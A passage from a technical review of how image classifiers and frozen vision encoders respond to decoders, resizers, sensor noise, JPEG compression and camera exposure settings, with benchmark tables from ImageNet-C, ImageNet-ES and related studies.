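Here $\mathrm{ACC}$ is the original accuracy and $\mathrm{ACC}_s$ is the accuracy with decoder or resizer $s$. In *SysNoise*, a new decoder lowers the accuracy of both the quarter-width ResNet-18 and the half-width MobileNetV2 by 1.98 points, which is 4.0% of the ResNet's accuracy and 3.0% of the MobileNet's. This measure compares each result with the original pipeline's, which NSD may not do.

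Neither measure changes when equal numbers of pictures switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right. To measure robustness to attacks, Tang and colleagues take the pictures a network normally classifies correctly and calculate the share it still gets right under every attack. The same calculation would work for decoders and resizers. If a network classifies 76% of pictures correctly with the training pipeline and 72% correctly with every pipeline, including that one, it keeps 72/76, or about 95%, of its correct answers. Instability would be at least 4%, and higher if the network classifies some pictures correctly only under an alternative pipeline. The calculation needs only the predictions that a benchmark already has to produce to work out NSD.

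Another problem with single-number measures, according to Liu and colleagues, is that two benchmarks can rank the same designs differently because they test different strengths of attack. Their paper therefore plots accuracy against attack strength. A decoder has no strength setting, so this method doesn't carry over directly. For resizers, a tester could plot accuracy against the factor by which the picture shrinks, which would also show whether results from small ImageNet files hold for full-size phone photos.

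### Newer networks

The tests of system noise described so far all use designs from 2021 or earlier. Many current systems instead use a frozen encoder, a pretrained network that turns each picture into a list of numbers (an embedding) for a simpler classifier. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compares two families of these encoders, CLIP (in ResNet and ViT versions) and DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels. The paper applies nine kinds of alteration, including JPEG compression, blur and added noise, but doesn't swap decoders or resizers.

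One of its measures is the cosine similarity between the embeddings $u$ and $v$ of a picture before and after the change:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. Because the measure compares each picture with its own altered version, it picks up changes that cancel out in NSD, and it needs no labels. It can't show whether the label changes, because that also depends on the classifier and on how close the picture was to the boundary between two classes, so a similarity of 0.99 could leave one picture's label unchanged but change another's.

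As of October 2026, there seem to be no published tests of software swaps on DINOv3, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) or ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt would be especially useful to test because it is a CNN trained with a recipe much like Swin's. Comparing the two would come closer to isolating the effect of architecture than RobustART's recipe did, without training either network under conditions that suit it badly.

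## Tests with added sensor noise and JPEG compression

Swapping a decoder or a resizer barely changes how a photo looks, but a noisy sensor or a low JPEG quality setting can visibly degrade it. Researchers usually study these stronger effects by adding artificial noise to existing photos or compressing them again, then measuring how much accuracy falls. These tests are easy to run, so researchers have applied them to networks they have not tested with software swaps, including frozen encoders. The results depend heavily on the strength of the alteration and on what the network has to recognise. JPEG settings that reduced the accuracy of object classifiers by 2 or 3 percentage points reduced that of one detector of AI-generated images by 32 points.

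### How ImageNet-C corrupts and scores

ImageNet-C applies each of its 15 corruptions to the ImageNet test images at five severities. Four of the corruptions imitate the effects of a sensor or a file format. The table gives their mildest and strongest settings in the benchmark's public code.

| Corruption | What the code does | Mildest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds a random number from a bell curve to every value | 20 levels (standard deviation) | 97 levels |
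| Shot noise | Redraws every value as a random photon count | 60 photons for white | 3 photons for white |
| Impulse noise | Turns a share of the values fully dark or fully bright | 3% | 27% |
| JPEG | Saves the picture at low quality | Quality 25 | Quality 7 |

For shot noise, the code scales each value $x$ to between 0 and 1 and computes

$$x' = \frac{\mathrm{Poisson}(c\,x)}{c}$$

where $c$ is the number of photons that a white pixel would collect. At $c = 60$, a mid-grey pixel collects 30 photons on average, so its noise is $\sqrt{30}/60$, or about 23 levels out of 255. Gaussian noise has the same strength in dark and bright areas.

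To score a network on a corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a CNN from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

A corruption error (CE) of 100% therefore means that the network does as badly as AlexNet. The main score, mCE, is the mean CE over all 15 corruptions.

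ResNet-50 has a CE of 80% for Gaussian noise. AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of those images on average, so ResNet-50 misclassifies about 0.80 × 88.6 = 71%. Converting other published scores in the same way gives these error rates, in per cent:

| Network | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44 | 89 | 89 | 92 | 61 |
| SqueezeNet | 42 | 95 | 95 | 97 | 81 |
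| VGG-19 | 28 | 79 | 81 | 88 | 57 |
| ResNet-18 | 30 | 77 | 79 | 84 | 52 |
| ResNet-50 | 24 | 71 | 73 | 77 | 47 |

Noise roughly triples ResNet-50's error, and JPEG compression doubles it. Accuracy on clean images does not reliably predict these increases. SqueezeNet, a very small network, does slightly better than AlexNet on clean images but misclassifies 81% of the compressed ones, 20 percentage points more than AlexNet.

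A second score, relative CE, subtracts each network's clean error before dividing, so it measures how much accuracy the network loses to the corruption. The two scores can rank networks in opposite orders. Under JPEG compression, ResNet-50 has a CE of 77% but a relative CE of 132%, because it loses about 23 points of accuracy while AlexNet loses only 17. ResNet-50 is still the better choice for compressed pictures, since it makes fewer errors on them. Relative CE is more comparable to the accuracy losses in *SysNoise*.

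The baseline network determines how much each corruption counts toward the mean corruption error (mCE). With AlexNet as the baseline, one extra percentage point of error on JPEG-compressed images raises the mCE about 1.5 times as much as one extra point on images with Gaussian noise, because AlexNet's error is lower on the JPEG images. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do in place of AlexNet, but another one could change the ranking of networks with similar scores.

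The same paper uses a companion dataset with much weaker noise, ImageNet-P, to measure flip probability, the share of labels that change. Based on the paper's figures, ResNet-50 changes about 14% of its labels under faint Gaussian noise and 17% under faint shot noise.

### ViT and ResNet

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four CNNs on blurred, noisy, low-contrast and compressed images. Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most, while JPEG compression clearly reduced it only at very low quality.

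Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) compared vision transformers with ResNets on ImageNet-C in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) or Google's JFT-300M (300 million), and all were then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table pairs networks with nearly the same accuracy on clean images.

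| Pretraining images | Network | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | ResNet-101x1 | 78.0 | 50.2 | 27.8 |
| 1.3 million | ViT-B/16 | 77.9 | 52.2 | 25.7 |
| 12.8 million | ResNet-101x3 | 84.5 | 63.1 | 21.4 |
| 12.8 million | ViT-B/16 | 84.0 | 65.8 | 18.2 |
| 300 million | ResNet-152x4 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 13.9 |
| 300 million | ViT-L/16 | 87.1 | 76.1 | 11.0 |

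In each pair, the transformer loses 2 to 3 fewer points. Pretraining on more data helps far more. ViT-L/16 scores 49.3% on ImageNet-C after pretraining on the smallest set, 27 points below its score after pretraining on the largest.

These averages cover all 15 corruptions and four extra ones. The paper shows separate results for noise and JPEG only in charts, but it reports that transformers did better than ResNets on most corruptions with the largest pretraining set. It also says that transformers trained on the smallest set are less robust than ResNets of comparable size. That is true of ViT-L/16 but not of ViT-B/16, which scores higher on ImageNet-C than ResNet-50x3 (51.1%), a model with more than twice as many weights.

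The benefit of more pretraining data doesn't seem to extend to software swaps, since pretraining on ImageNet-21K made networks less stable in Tang and colleagues' tests.

### How far embeddings move

ImageNet-C's settings are harsh, and most of the networks researchers first tested on it are now old. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, from April 2026, tested four CLIP encoders and two DINOv2 encoders with milder settings. Its Gaussian noise ranges from 5 to about 26 levels and its JPEG quality from 70 down to 30, so even its strongest compression is lighter than the lightest in ImageNet-C.

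The paper makes five altered versions of a picture for each perturbation and computes their embeddings. It measures movement by the radius $r$, called the DivergenceRadius, of the smallest ball that encloses these embeddings. Every embedding has length 1, so the radius lies between 0 and 1. Two embeddings in the ball are at most $2r$ apart, so the angle between them is at most $2\arcsin(r)$.

For JPEG compression of ImageNet images, the average radius is 0.084 for CLIP's ViT-L/14 and 0.038 for the DINOv2 encoder of the same design. These radii correspond to angles of at most about 10 and 4 degrees, or cosine similarities of at least 0.986 and 0.997. DINOv2 also has the smaller radius under Gaussian noise, but under defocus blur its radius is larger, at 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP.

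Based on such figures, the paper calls the encoders generally non-robust. The radius alone can't establish that, since a useless encoder that gave every picture the same embedding would have a perfect radius of zero.

The outputs of CLIP's transformers changed less than those of its ResNets of similar size under all nine perturbations, in line with the comparison on ImageNet-C. Size had no consistent effect. The outputs of larger CLIP encoders mostly changed more than those of smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 encoder's outputs changed less than the smaller one's.

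The accuracy losses are a better measure of the damage. In the paper's tests, CLIP had no extra training and classified each picture by matching it to the most similar text label, while DINOv2 had a single trained layer added for classification. The table shows accuracy in per cent on ImageNet and on Food101, a collection of photos of 101 dishes. Each score for altered images is an average over the range of settings.

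| Picture | CLIP ViT-L/14, ImageNet | DINOv2 ViT-g/14, ImageNet | CLIP ViT-L/14, Food101 | DINOv2 ViT-g/14, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 68.4 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| JPEG | 65.1 | 84.6 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 89.7 |
| Defocus blur | 60.1 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

On ImageNet, compression lowers accuracy by 2 to 3 points and noise by 1 to 2, similar to the drops from many of the software swaps in *SysNoise*. Both lower accuracy more on Food101. This may be because dishes differ mainly in fine texture, which noise and compression damage first, but the paper doesn't test this. DINOv2 loses less accuracy than CLIP in all the cases shown, but the two also use different kinds of classifier, so the encoder may not be the only reason.

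How far a perturbation moves the embeddings predicts the loss of accuracy fairly well. Across the nine perturbations, the correlation between average radius and accuracy loss is between 0.89 and 0.94. But the perturbation that moves CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet pictures the most, defocus blur, lowers its accuracy by 8.3 points, while frosted-glass blur lowers it by 9.4.

### Camera and processing traces in embeddings

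If compression always moves an embedding in a similar direction, the embedding holds information about the compression. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in 47 frozen encoders. Twenty-four were trained on images paired with text (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP), 11 on labelled images, and 12 on images alone (such as DINOv2).

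To find traces of processing, researchers gave each training picture a random setting and trained a simple linear classifier to predict that setting from the embedding. The six JPEG settings combined a quality of 75, 85 or 95 with full or reduced colour resolution. With the best image-text encoders, the classifier predicted the JPEG setting correctly more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It predicted the amount of sharpening and resizing equally well. The interpolation method was hardest to predict, though accuracy with the best encoders was still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

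Few people would notice the difference between JPEG qualities of 85 and 95. The encoders trained only on images generally had the weakest traces, which fits with DINOv2 moving less under JPEG compression.

Traces of the camera are harder to isolate, because people photograph different things with different cameras. Photos taken with a long lens, for example, are more likely to show birds. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photos from Flickr with their camera metadata and made sure that no photographer appeared in both the training and test sets. They also blacked out the central 95% of each picture, which was enough to stop the encoders from recognising the subject. A classifier could still use the remaining border to identify the manufacturer, out of nine, more than 20% of the time with every image-text encoder and more than 30% with some (guessing gives 11%). No encoder trained on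 images alone reached 30%. The border may still contain a few clues about the scene, so some of this accuracy may not come from the camera itself.

How much harm the trace does depends on whether it correlates with the class. Suppose a program gives each new picture the label of the most similar picture in a collection. The new picture shows a cat and was saved at JPEG quality 75. Its similarity is 0.80 to the closest cat in the collection and 0.78 to the closest dog, before adding 0.03 for any picture saved at the same JPEG setting.

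- If the whole collection has quality 95, the cat wins by 0.80 to 0.78.
- If only the cats have quality 75, the cat wins more easily, by 0.83 to 0.78.
- If only the dogs have quality 75, the dog wins by 0.81 to 0.80.

Ramos and colleagues tested all three cases on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of photos of plants and animals. In the first case, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when all pictures shared one setting. In the other two, it changed considerably for some encoders. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made no difference. Image-text encoders were the most sensitive. Standard robustness tests cover only the first case, so they can miss the larger changes seen in the other two.

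Those experiments impose an extreme pattern on the data, but milder versions could easily arise. If a shop photographs its shoes with one phone and its bags with another, the phone becomes a clue to the class. That clue is misleading when someone photographs a bag with the phone used for shoes.

A test with 730 pairs of photos shows that real cameras can have this effect too. Each pair shows the same scene, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photo, each encoder had to find the other photo of the same scene in a collection. All the encoders did worse when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the given photo. One encoder's score fell from near-perfect to below 85%. Nearly all the phones were also newer than the cameras, so the effect of phone processing can't be separated from that of several years of progress in sensors.

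Encoders that learn from images alone usually train on pictures with strong random changes of colour and sharpness, which may teach them to ignore processing and camera traces. When Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model with such changes, its processing traces became much weaker and disturbed classification less. Camera traces also weakened, but less consistently. This training can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP models hold relatively little information about JPEG settings without it.

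### JPEG compression matters more for some tasks

Image-text encoders also process the images for many vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of these models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, on questions about points marked in a picture, such as which of two points is closer to the camera. Changing the JPEG compression of the pictures changed the results significantly and altered the models' ranking. The same change made no significant difference on MME, a more conventional benchmark that depends less on fine visual detail.

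One likely reason is that models answer the marked-point tasks with less confidence, so a slight change in the pixels is more likely to change an answer. Feng and colleagues put typical accuracy on such tasks at 30 to 60%, compared with 80 to 90% on more mature ones.

Small benchmarks make the rankings even less reliable. BLINK, the best-known benchmark of this type, has only about 100 questions per task, so two or three changed answers can swap closely ranked models. Feng and colleagues also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from a larger collection and found that the ranking changed from set to set. A change in ranking on BLINK after recompression is therefore weak evidence that one model handles JPEG files better than another. The contrast between BLINK and MME is better evidence that compression affects some tasks more than others.

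The contrast is even larger for detectors of AI-generated images. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection*, trained a small classifier on frozen DINOv2 embeddings to separate real photos from generated ones. Its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 56.8% at JPEG quality 70 and to 52.3% at quality 30, where guessing would give 50%. They compared it with B-Free, an earlier detector made by fine-tuning the whole DINOv2 network. The table compares both with the object classifiers above, showing accuracy in per cent averaged over qualities from 30 to 70.

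| System | Task | Unaltered | JPEG | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14, frozen | 1,000 object classes | 86.6 | 84.6 | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, frozen | 1,000 object classes | 68.4 | 65.1 | 3.3 |
| B-Free | Real or generated | 90.1 | 82.6 | 7.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, frozen | Real or generated | 86.2 | 54.1 | 32.1 |

JPEG compression preserves the outline of an object such as a cat, but often removes the faint patterns that image generators leave. DINOv2's embeddings change only slightly under this compression, so a detector of generated images that uses the frozen encoder must rely on very small differences between embeddings. An encoder that appears stable in an ImageNet test can therefore still fail at another task.

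B-Free shows that a detector can keep most of its accuracy under compression. Its training included compressed, blurred and resized pictures, and it combines predictions from five crops of each picture, so its advantage doesn't come from fine-tuning alone. At JPEG quality 30, its accuracy falls by 10 points, but the chance that it gives a random generated image a higher score than a random real one falls only from 98.7% to 94.8%. Compression probably shifts many scores past the fixed threshold that separates "real" from "generated", and a different threshold for compressed pictures might recover some of the lost accuracy.

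### Noise added too late, and RAW-Bench

Except for the camera comparisons, these tests all alter finished images, so the added noise doesn't pass through the image signal processor (ISP), which reshapes real sensor noise. For example, ImageNet-C's shot noise is stronger in bright areas, but a camera's tone curve usually removes or even reverses that pattern.

The amount of noise is also unrealistic for most photos. ImageNet-C adds its noise after shrinking the picture to the network's input size. If each pixel of a shrunken phone photo averages about 137 sensor pixels, the mildest setting, 60 photons for a white pixel, is less than half a photon per sensor pixel. This estimate ignores the ISP, but it suggests that even the mildest setting matches a photo taken in near-darkness. The large accuracy losses on ImageNet-C are therefore weak evidence of how networks handle photos taken in ordinary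 light.

Tests of JPEG compression have a different problem, since the "clean" photos in ImageNet are already JPEGs. Suppose a DCT coefficient is 14 before any compression. A first save with a step of 16 stores it as 16. A second save with a finer step of 10 rounds 16/10 = 1.6 to 2 and restores 20. Saving the uncompressed photo once with a step of 10 would have given 10. The test measures the harm of compressing a picture again, which may be larger or smaller than the harm of compressing it once. Ramos and colleagues note that they, too, added their processing to whatever processing the pictures had already undergone.

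RAW-Bench, which Cui and colleagues introduced with *RAW-Adapter*, avoids both problems by corrupting raw sensor data before any processing. Its 17 types of corruption cover light level, weather, blur, degradation inside the camera and differences in how cameras respond to colour. Demosaicing and the tone curve then reshape the corruption much as they would in a real camera, and no earlier JPEG compression affects the results.

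This approach requires labelled raw photos, which are scarce, and ImageNet has none. RAW-Bench covers object detection and segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) but not whole-image classification, so its scores aren't comparable with the top-1 accuracies above. In *SysNoise*, software changes also reduced detectors' scores by a larger share than classifiers' scores, so losses on RAW-Bench may overstate what a classifier would lose.

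## Experiments with real cameras

Even a simulation that starts from raw data leaves out the lens, the manufacturer's ISP and the program that sets the exposure. Testing these requires real photographs, but it is then hard to keep everything else the same. Researchers have mostly done this by photographing pictures displayed on a screen or printed on paper, so that the content stays fixed while the camera or its settings change.

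### Five phones in front of one screen

Cidon and colleagues mounted five phones (a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and models from LG, HTC and Motorola) in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. An app on each phone displayed a picture on the screen and then photographed it. The 1,537 pictures came from Flickr, Amazon and the team's own cameras, and showed water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks. The team ran all the photos through the same MobileNetV2, trained on ImageNet, and checked its labels by hand. For a bottle of red wine, they accepted both "wine bottle" and "red wine".

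Accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%, but 14 to 17% of the images were unstable, meaning that they were classified correctly on at least one phone and incorrectly on at least one other. If 15% of images are unstable, these accuracies imply that between 62% and 76% of the images must be classified correctly on at least one phone. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of those images get a wrong label on another phone.

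Predictions for repeated shots from a single phone also disagreed, but much less often. Those shots differed in angle as well as in sensor noise, so noise alone must explain only a small part of the disagreement between phones. Position may explain some of it, because five phones can't occupy the same spot and their lenses frame the screen differently.

The confidence scores fit the earlier account of narrow margins. On most unstable images, the network had low confidence in both its right and its wrong answers. But on a noticeable group of images, its confidence was very high with one phone and low with another. For those images, the differences between the phones' pictures must have had a large effect on the network's output.

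### Separating the causes

Cidon and colleagues changed one stage at a time to find the source of the disagreement. The compression and ISP tests started from raw photos, which only the Samsung and the iPhone could save.

| What varied | Versions compared | Accuracy (%) | Instability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole phone | 5 | 59–64 | 14–17 |
| JPEG quality (100, 85, 50) | 3 | 54.0–54.5 | 7.6 |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 4 | 53.9–55.2 | 9.7 |
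| Software ISP | 2 | 50.0 and 54.8 | 14.1 |
| Processor and operating system | 5 | not given | 0.64 |

Lowering the JPEG quality from 100 to 50 shrank the average file from 3.05 to 0.25 megabytes and slightly raised accuracy. But 7.6% of the images were classified correctly at one quality and incorrectly at another, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss.

The ISP result stands out because it comes from only two versions of each photo, and adding versions can raise instability but not lower it. The team converted the same raw photos with Adobe Photoshop and with ImageMagick, a free image-processing program, and saved both results without compression. Accuracy was 4.8 points higher with ImageMagick, and instability was 14.1%. The network was therefore right only on the ImageMagick version for about 9.5% of the images, and only on the Photoshop version for about 4.7%.

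These two programs are only stand-ins for phone ISPs, which outsiders cannot access on any phone. The programs may differ from each other more or less than two phones' ISPs do, since many phones adjust their processing to the scene. The ISP also may not cause most of the disagreement between phones, because instability fell only slightly when the team converted raw photos from both phones with the same program. The team suggests this could be because a phone's "raw" file has already been through part of its ISP, but differences in lenses, sensors and framing could explain the result equally well.

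The percentages in the table can't be added to get the total instability, because compression and ISP differences can affect predictions on the same images. The figures for quality, format and ISP already sum to about 31%, twice the instability of the whole phones.

To test the processors without the cameras, Cidon and colleagues ran an app on five other phones, each with a different chip, and gave it identical files from Caltech101, an older collection of object photos. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones returned exactly the same predictions and confidences as each other. The Samsung, Google and Sony phones also matched one another, but their results differed slightly from those of the first pair. The team compared the decoded pixels and found the same split, which pointed to JPEG decoding. With PNG files, instability dropped from 0.64% to zero.

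This is good evidence that an ordinary app can get the same answers from different phone chips. It is weaker evidence about apps that use a phone's AI accelerator at lower precision. The 0.64% comes from different pictures than the other rows, so a direct comparison is risky, but the choice of pictures probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

### Varying light and exposure

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) used one camera and varied its settings, whereas the phone study left each camera on its own settings. The researchers built a dark room with two ceiling lamps, a television and a Canon camera, and displayed 2,000 pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photos.

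Half of the pictures form the test set. The team photographed each of them with the lamps on and off, five times with automatic exposure and once with each of 27 manual settings. These settings cover every combination of three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16). For the other half, meant for tuning, the team used 64 manual settings.

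The full range of ISO values changes brightness by a factor of 64, shutter speeds by 250 and apertures by about 10, so the brightest combination of settings is roughly 160,000 times as bright as the darkest. Many of the photos are therefore bound to be almost black or almost white.

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse a year later in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*. They printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 sheets of PVC and photographed them with the same type of camera and the same settings. Prints don't emit light, so the team could no longer take photos in complete darkness. The two lamps now gave six combinations of strength and direction, for a total of 192,000 photos.

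The 2025 paper tested 12 networks on both datasets. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of them, where "manual" is the average over all 27 settings. The scores are higher than usual for ImageNet because there are only 200 classes.

| Network | Original file | Screen, automatic | Screen, manual | Print, automatic | Print, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
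| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.2 | 51.8 | 58.3 | 21.8 | 14.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 90.7 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 34.2 | 21.4 |

Large networks with a lot of pretraining data lose the least accuracy, as they did with simulated noise. When images are photographed from a screen with automatic exposure, ResNet-50 loses 54 points and DINOv2-g only 10. When they are photographed from prints, even DINOv2-g loses 32 points.

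The oddest result is that, with images shown on a screen, nine of the 12 networks do worse with automatic exposure than they do on average across the manual settings, even though some of those settings produce nearly black pictures. Baek and colleagues conclude that automatic exposure suits human taste rather than the network. At least part of the explanation is probably simpler. Automatic exposure is set for medium overall brightness, so it tends to overexpose a glowing screen in a dark room.

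Several results suggest that automatic exposure lowered accuracy on the screen partly by overexposing the photos. Switching on the lamps, which brightens the surroundings, raised accuracy under automatic exposure by 2.4 to 4.4 points in the networks tested. Very short exposures also worked well on the screen. When EfficientNet-B0 used whichever of four photos taken at 1/1,000 of a second it classified with the most confidence, it reached 75.9% accuracy, far above its score with automatic exposure. On prints, the same procedure gave 2.8%, and automatic exposure beat the manual average for all 12 networks. But overexposure can't be the whole explanation, since some of the photos that ResNet-50 classified best were so light that people had trouble making out the subject.

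Accuracy on ImageNet-C doesn't reliably predict a network's accuracy on the ImageNet-ES photos. Adding two strong augmentation methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, to a ResNet-50's fine-tuning raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 1.3 points. But that fine-tuning used only about 1,000 pictures. Another ResNet-50, trained with both methods and more pretraining data, scored 21 points higher than the standard version on photos of the screen taken with automatic exposure.

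### What a photographed picture leaves out

Photographing images on a screen or in print keeps the content identical across thousands of shots and gives each shot a correct label, which would be very hard to do outdoors. However, the original image has already been through one camera, one ISP and usually one JPEG encoder, and the display adds faults of its own, such as glow, a limited range of brightness or a visible pixel grid.

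These faults may be large. If a network counts as correct whenever any of the 27 manual photos gives the right label, the 12 networks average 95.4% on the screen and 77.3% on prints. Weak lighting and the printing probably each account for some of that gap, but the two datasets can't separate their effects, so the low scores on prints can't be used to estimate how a camera affects accuracy in an ordinary room.

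Photographing a flat, motionless picture also removes two of the main effects of the camera settings. The picture has no depth, so a wide aperture puts nothing out of focus. Neither the picture nor the camera moves, so a slow shutter causes no blur. The experiments therefore measure mainly the effects of brightness and noise, and they make long exposures seem less harmful than they would be on a street or with a handheld camera.

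ImageNet-ES covers a wider range of camera settings than normal photography. In the half that Ramos and colleagues used, ISO goes up to 12,800, compared with 3,200 in their own collection from Flickr. They found that a simple classifier could predict the ISO, shutter speed and aperture of ImageNet-ES photos from frozen encoders' embeddings well above chance, and attributed this to the wide range of settings.

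Baek and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that real objects would be more realistic. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) addresses this by testing whether conclusions about exposure control hold when the photos are taken differently, and includes a pilot study with real objects.

### Choosing the exposure for the network

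If accuracy depends so much on exposure, a camera could choose its settings to suit the network. The 2025 paper proposes a method for this called Lens:

1. The camera photographs the scene with several different settings.
2. The network classifies all the photos in one batch, without any retraining.
3. For each photo, the software computes the network's confidence in its top class.
4. It keeps the photo with the highest confidence and uses the label from that photo.

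The confidence for a photo $x$ comes from the class scores $f_c(x)$:

$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

The fraction, known as softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose a dark photo of a bottle gives "lighter" with a confidence of 0.31, a medium one "water bottle" with 0.74 and a bright one "bubble" with 0.52. Lens keeps the medium photo and answers "water bottle". If the dark photo had given "lighter" with 0.80, Lens would have wrongly answered "lighter". The method therefore depends on how well confidence tracks correctness, and Baek and colleagues name overconfidence as its main weakness.

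Compared with automatic exposure, Lens raises average accuracy across the 12 networks from 59.8% to 85.6% on the screen and from 34.2% to 59.8% on prints. A network with Lens can also score higher than a much larger one without it. On the screen, EfficientNet-B3 with Lens scores 83.5%, while OpenCLIP-h, which has about 50 times as many weights, scores 79.0% with automatic exposure. The paper's headline gain of up to 47.58 points is measured against the average manual setting. The largest gain over automatic exposure is about 46.5 points, for ResNet-50 on the screen.

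Automatic exposure did so badly on the screen that it is a weak baseline. A better question is whether changing the settings for every scene beats choosing one good setting and leaving it alone. The 2025 paper does include such a fixed setting, but it uses the same one for all networks and for both datasets, although screens and prints need very different exposures. The 2024 paper has a fairer comparison for the screen, since it reports the best manual setting for each network on that dataset alone. Here are both, in per cent:

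| Network | Screen, best fixed setting for this network | Screen, Lens | Print, one setting for everything | Print, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.1 | 78.6 | 38.2 | 43.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 83.8 | 81.2 | 42.2 | 45.9 |
| SwinV2-B | 89.0 | 85.3 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 93.0 | 74.6 | 74.4 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.2 | 93.1 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

On the screen, a fixed setting beats Lens for all 11 networks in both papers. On prints, Lens is ahead by only 1.5 points on average, and a fixed setting chosen for prints alone would presumably have narrowed or reversed that lead. So most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding bad exposures rather than adapting to each picture.

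The fixed settings have an advantage because the researchers picked them afterwards using the correct labels, which Lens doesn't need. For a camera above a conveyor belt in steady light, someone could label a few hundred test shots and set the exposure once. Lens makes more sense where the light keeps changing. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* picks its fixed setting separately within each pipeline, which is a more demanding test for Lens.

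Taking many photos also takes time. Baek and colleagues give 2.41 seconds for all 27 settings and 0.16 seconds for the 18 quickest. These figures include only the exposure times. Nine photos at 1/4 of a second take 2.25 seconds, nine at 1/60 take 0.15 and nine at 1/1,000 take less than 0.01. A real camera also needs time to change its settings and read out the sensor, so 0.16 seconds is a lower limit. While collecting ImageNet-ES, the team paused for one second between settings.

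Leaving out the slow exposures did not reduce accuracy on the screen, where EfficientNet-B0 scored 78.6% with 18 settings and 77.8% with all 27. On the dimmer prints, omitting them lowered its accuracy from 39.6% to 31.4%. Six randomly chosen settings did slightly better there, at 32.4%, but took 0.53 seconds. A phone with a fixed aperture would have fewer settings to try.

### Voting over several photos

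Lens relies on a single photo, so one overconfident mistake decides the answer. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to the vision-language model CLIP and replaces the single photo with a vote. Its method, MVP, starts with the same 27 photos and makes 63 randomly cropped or flipped copies of each.

It then looks for photos that resemble normal ones inside the network. For each photo $i$, the software takes the 30% of its versions with the highest confidence and computes the mean $\mu_{i,l}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{i,l}$ of the values in each of the encoder's first $L = 3$ layers. It compares these with the same statistics for ImageNet pictures, $\mu_{s,l}$ and $\sigma^2_{s,l}$:

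$$S_i = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\lVert \mu_{i,l} - \mu_{s,l}\rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma^2_{i,l} - \sigma^2_{s,l}\rVert^2\right)$$

A score closer to zero means a closer match. The five best photos and their copies make 320 versions. The software keeps about nine of these, the 3% with the least uncertain predictions, and counts each one's predicted label as one vote.

The table compares percentage scores for the full method and simpler ones. All of them use CLIP with MaPLe, which adds a few trained vectors to the model's inputs. CLIP with MaPLe scores 89.0% on the original files.

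| Method | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 52.57 | 39.47 |
| Lens | 84.40 | 64.68 |
| Vote over all 27 photos | 87.25 | 66.37 |
| Vote over 320 versions of one photo | 86.90 | 66.72 |
| Vote over five photos (MVP) | 87.85 | 67.28 |

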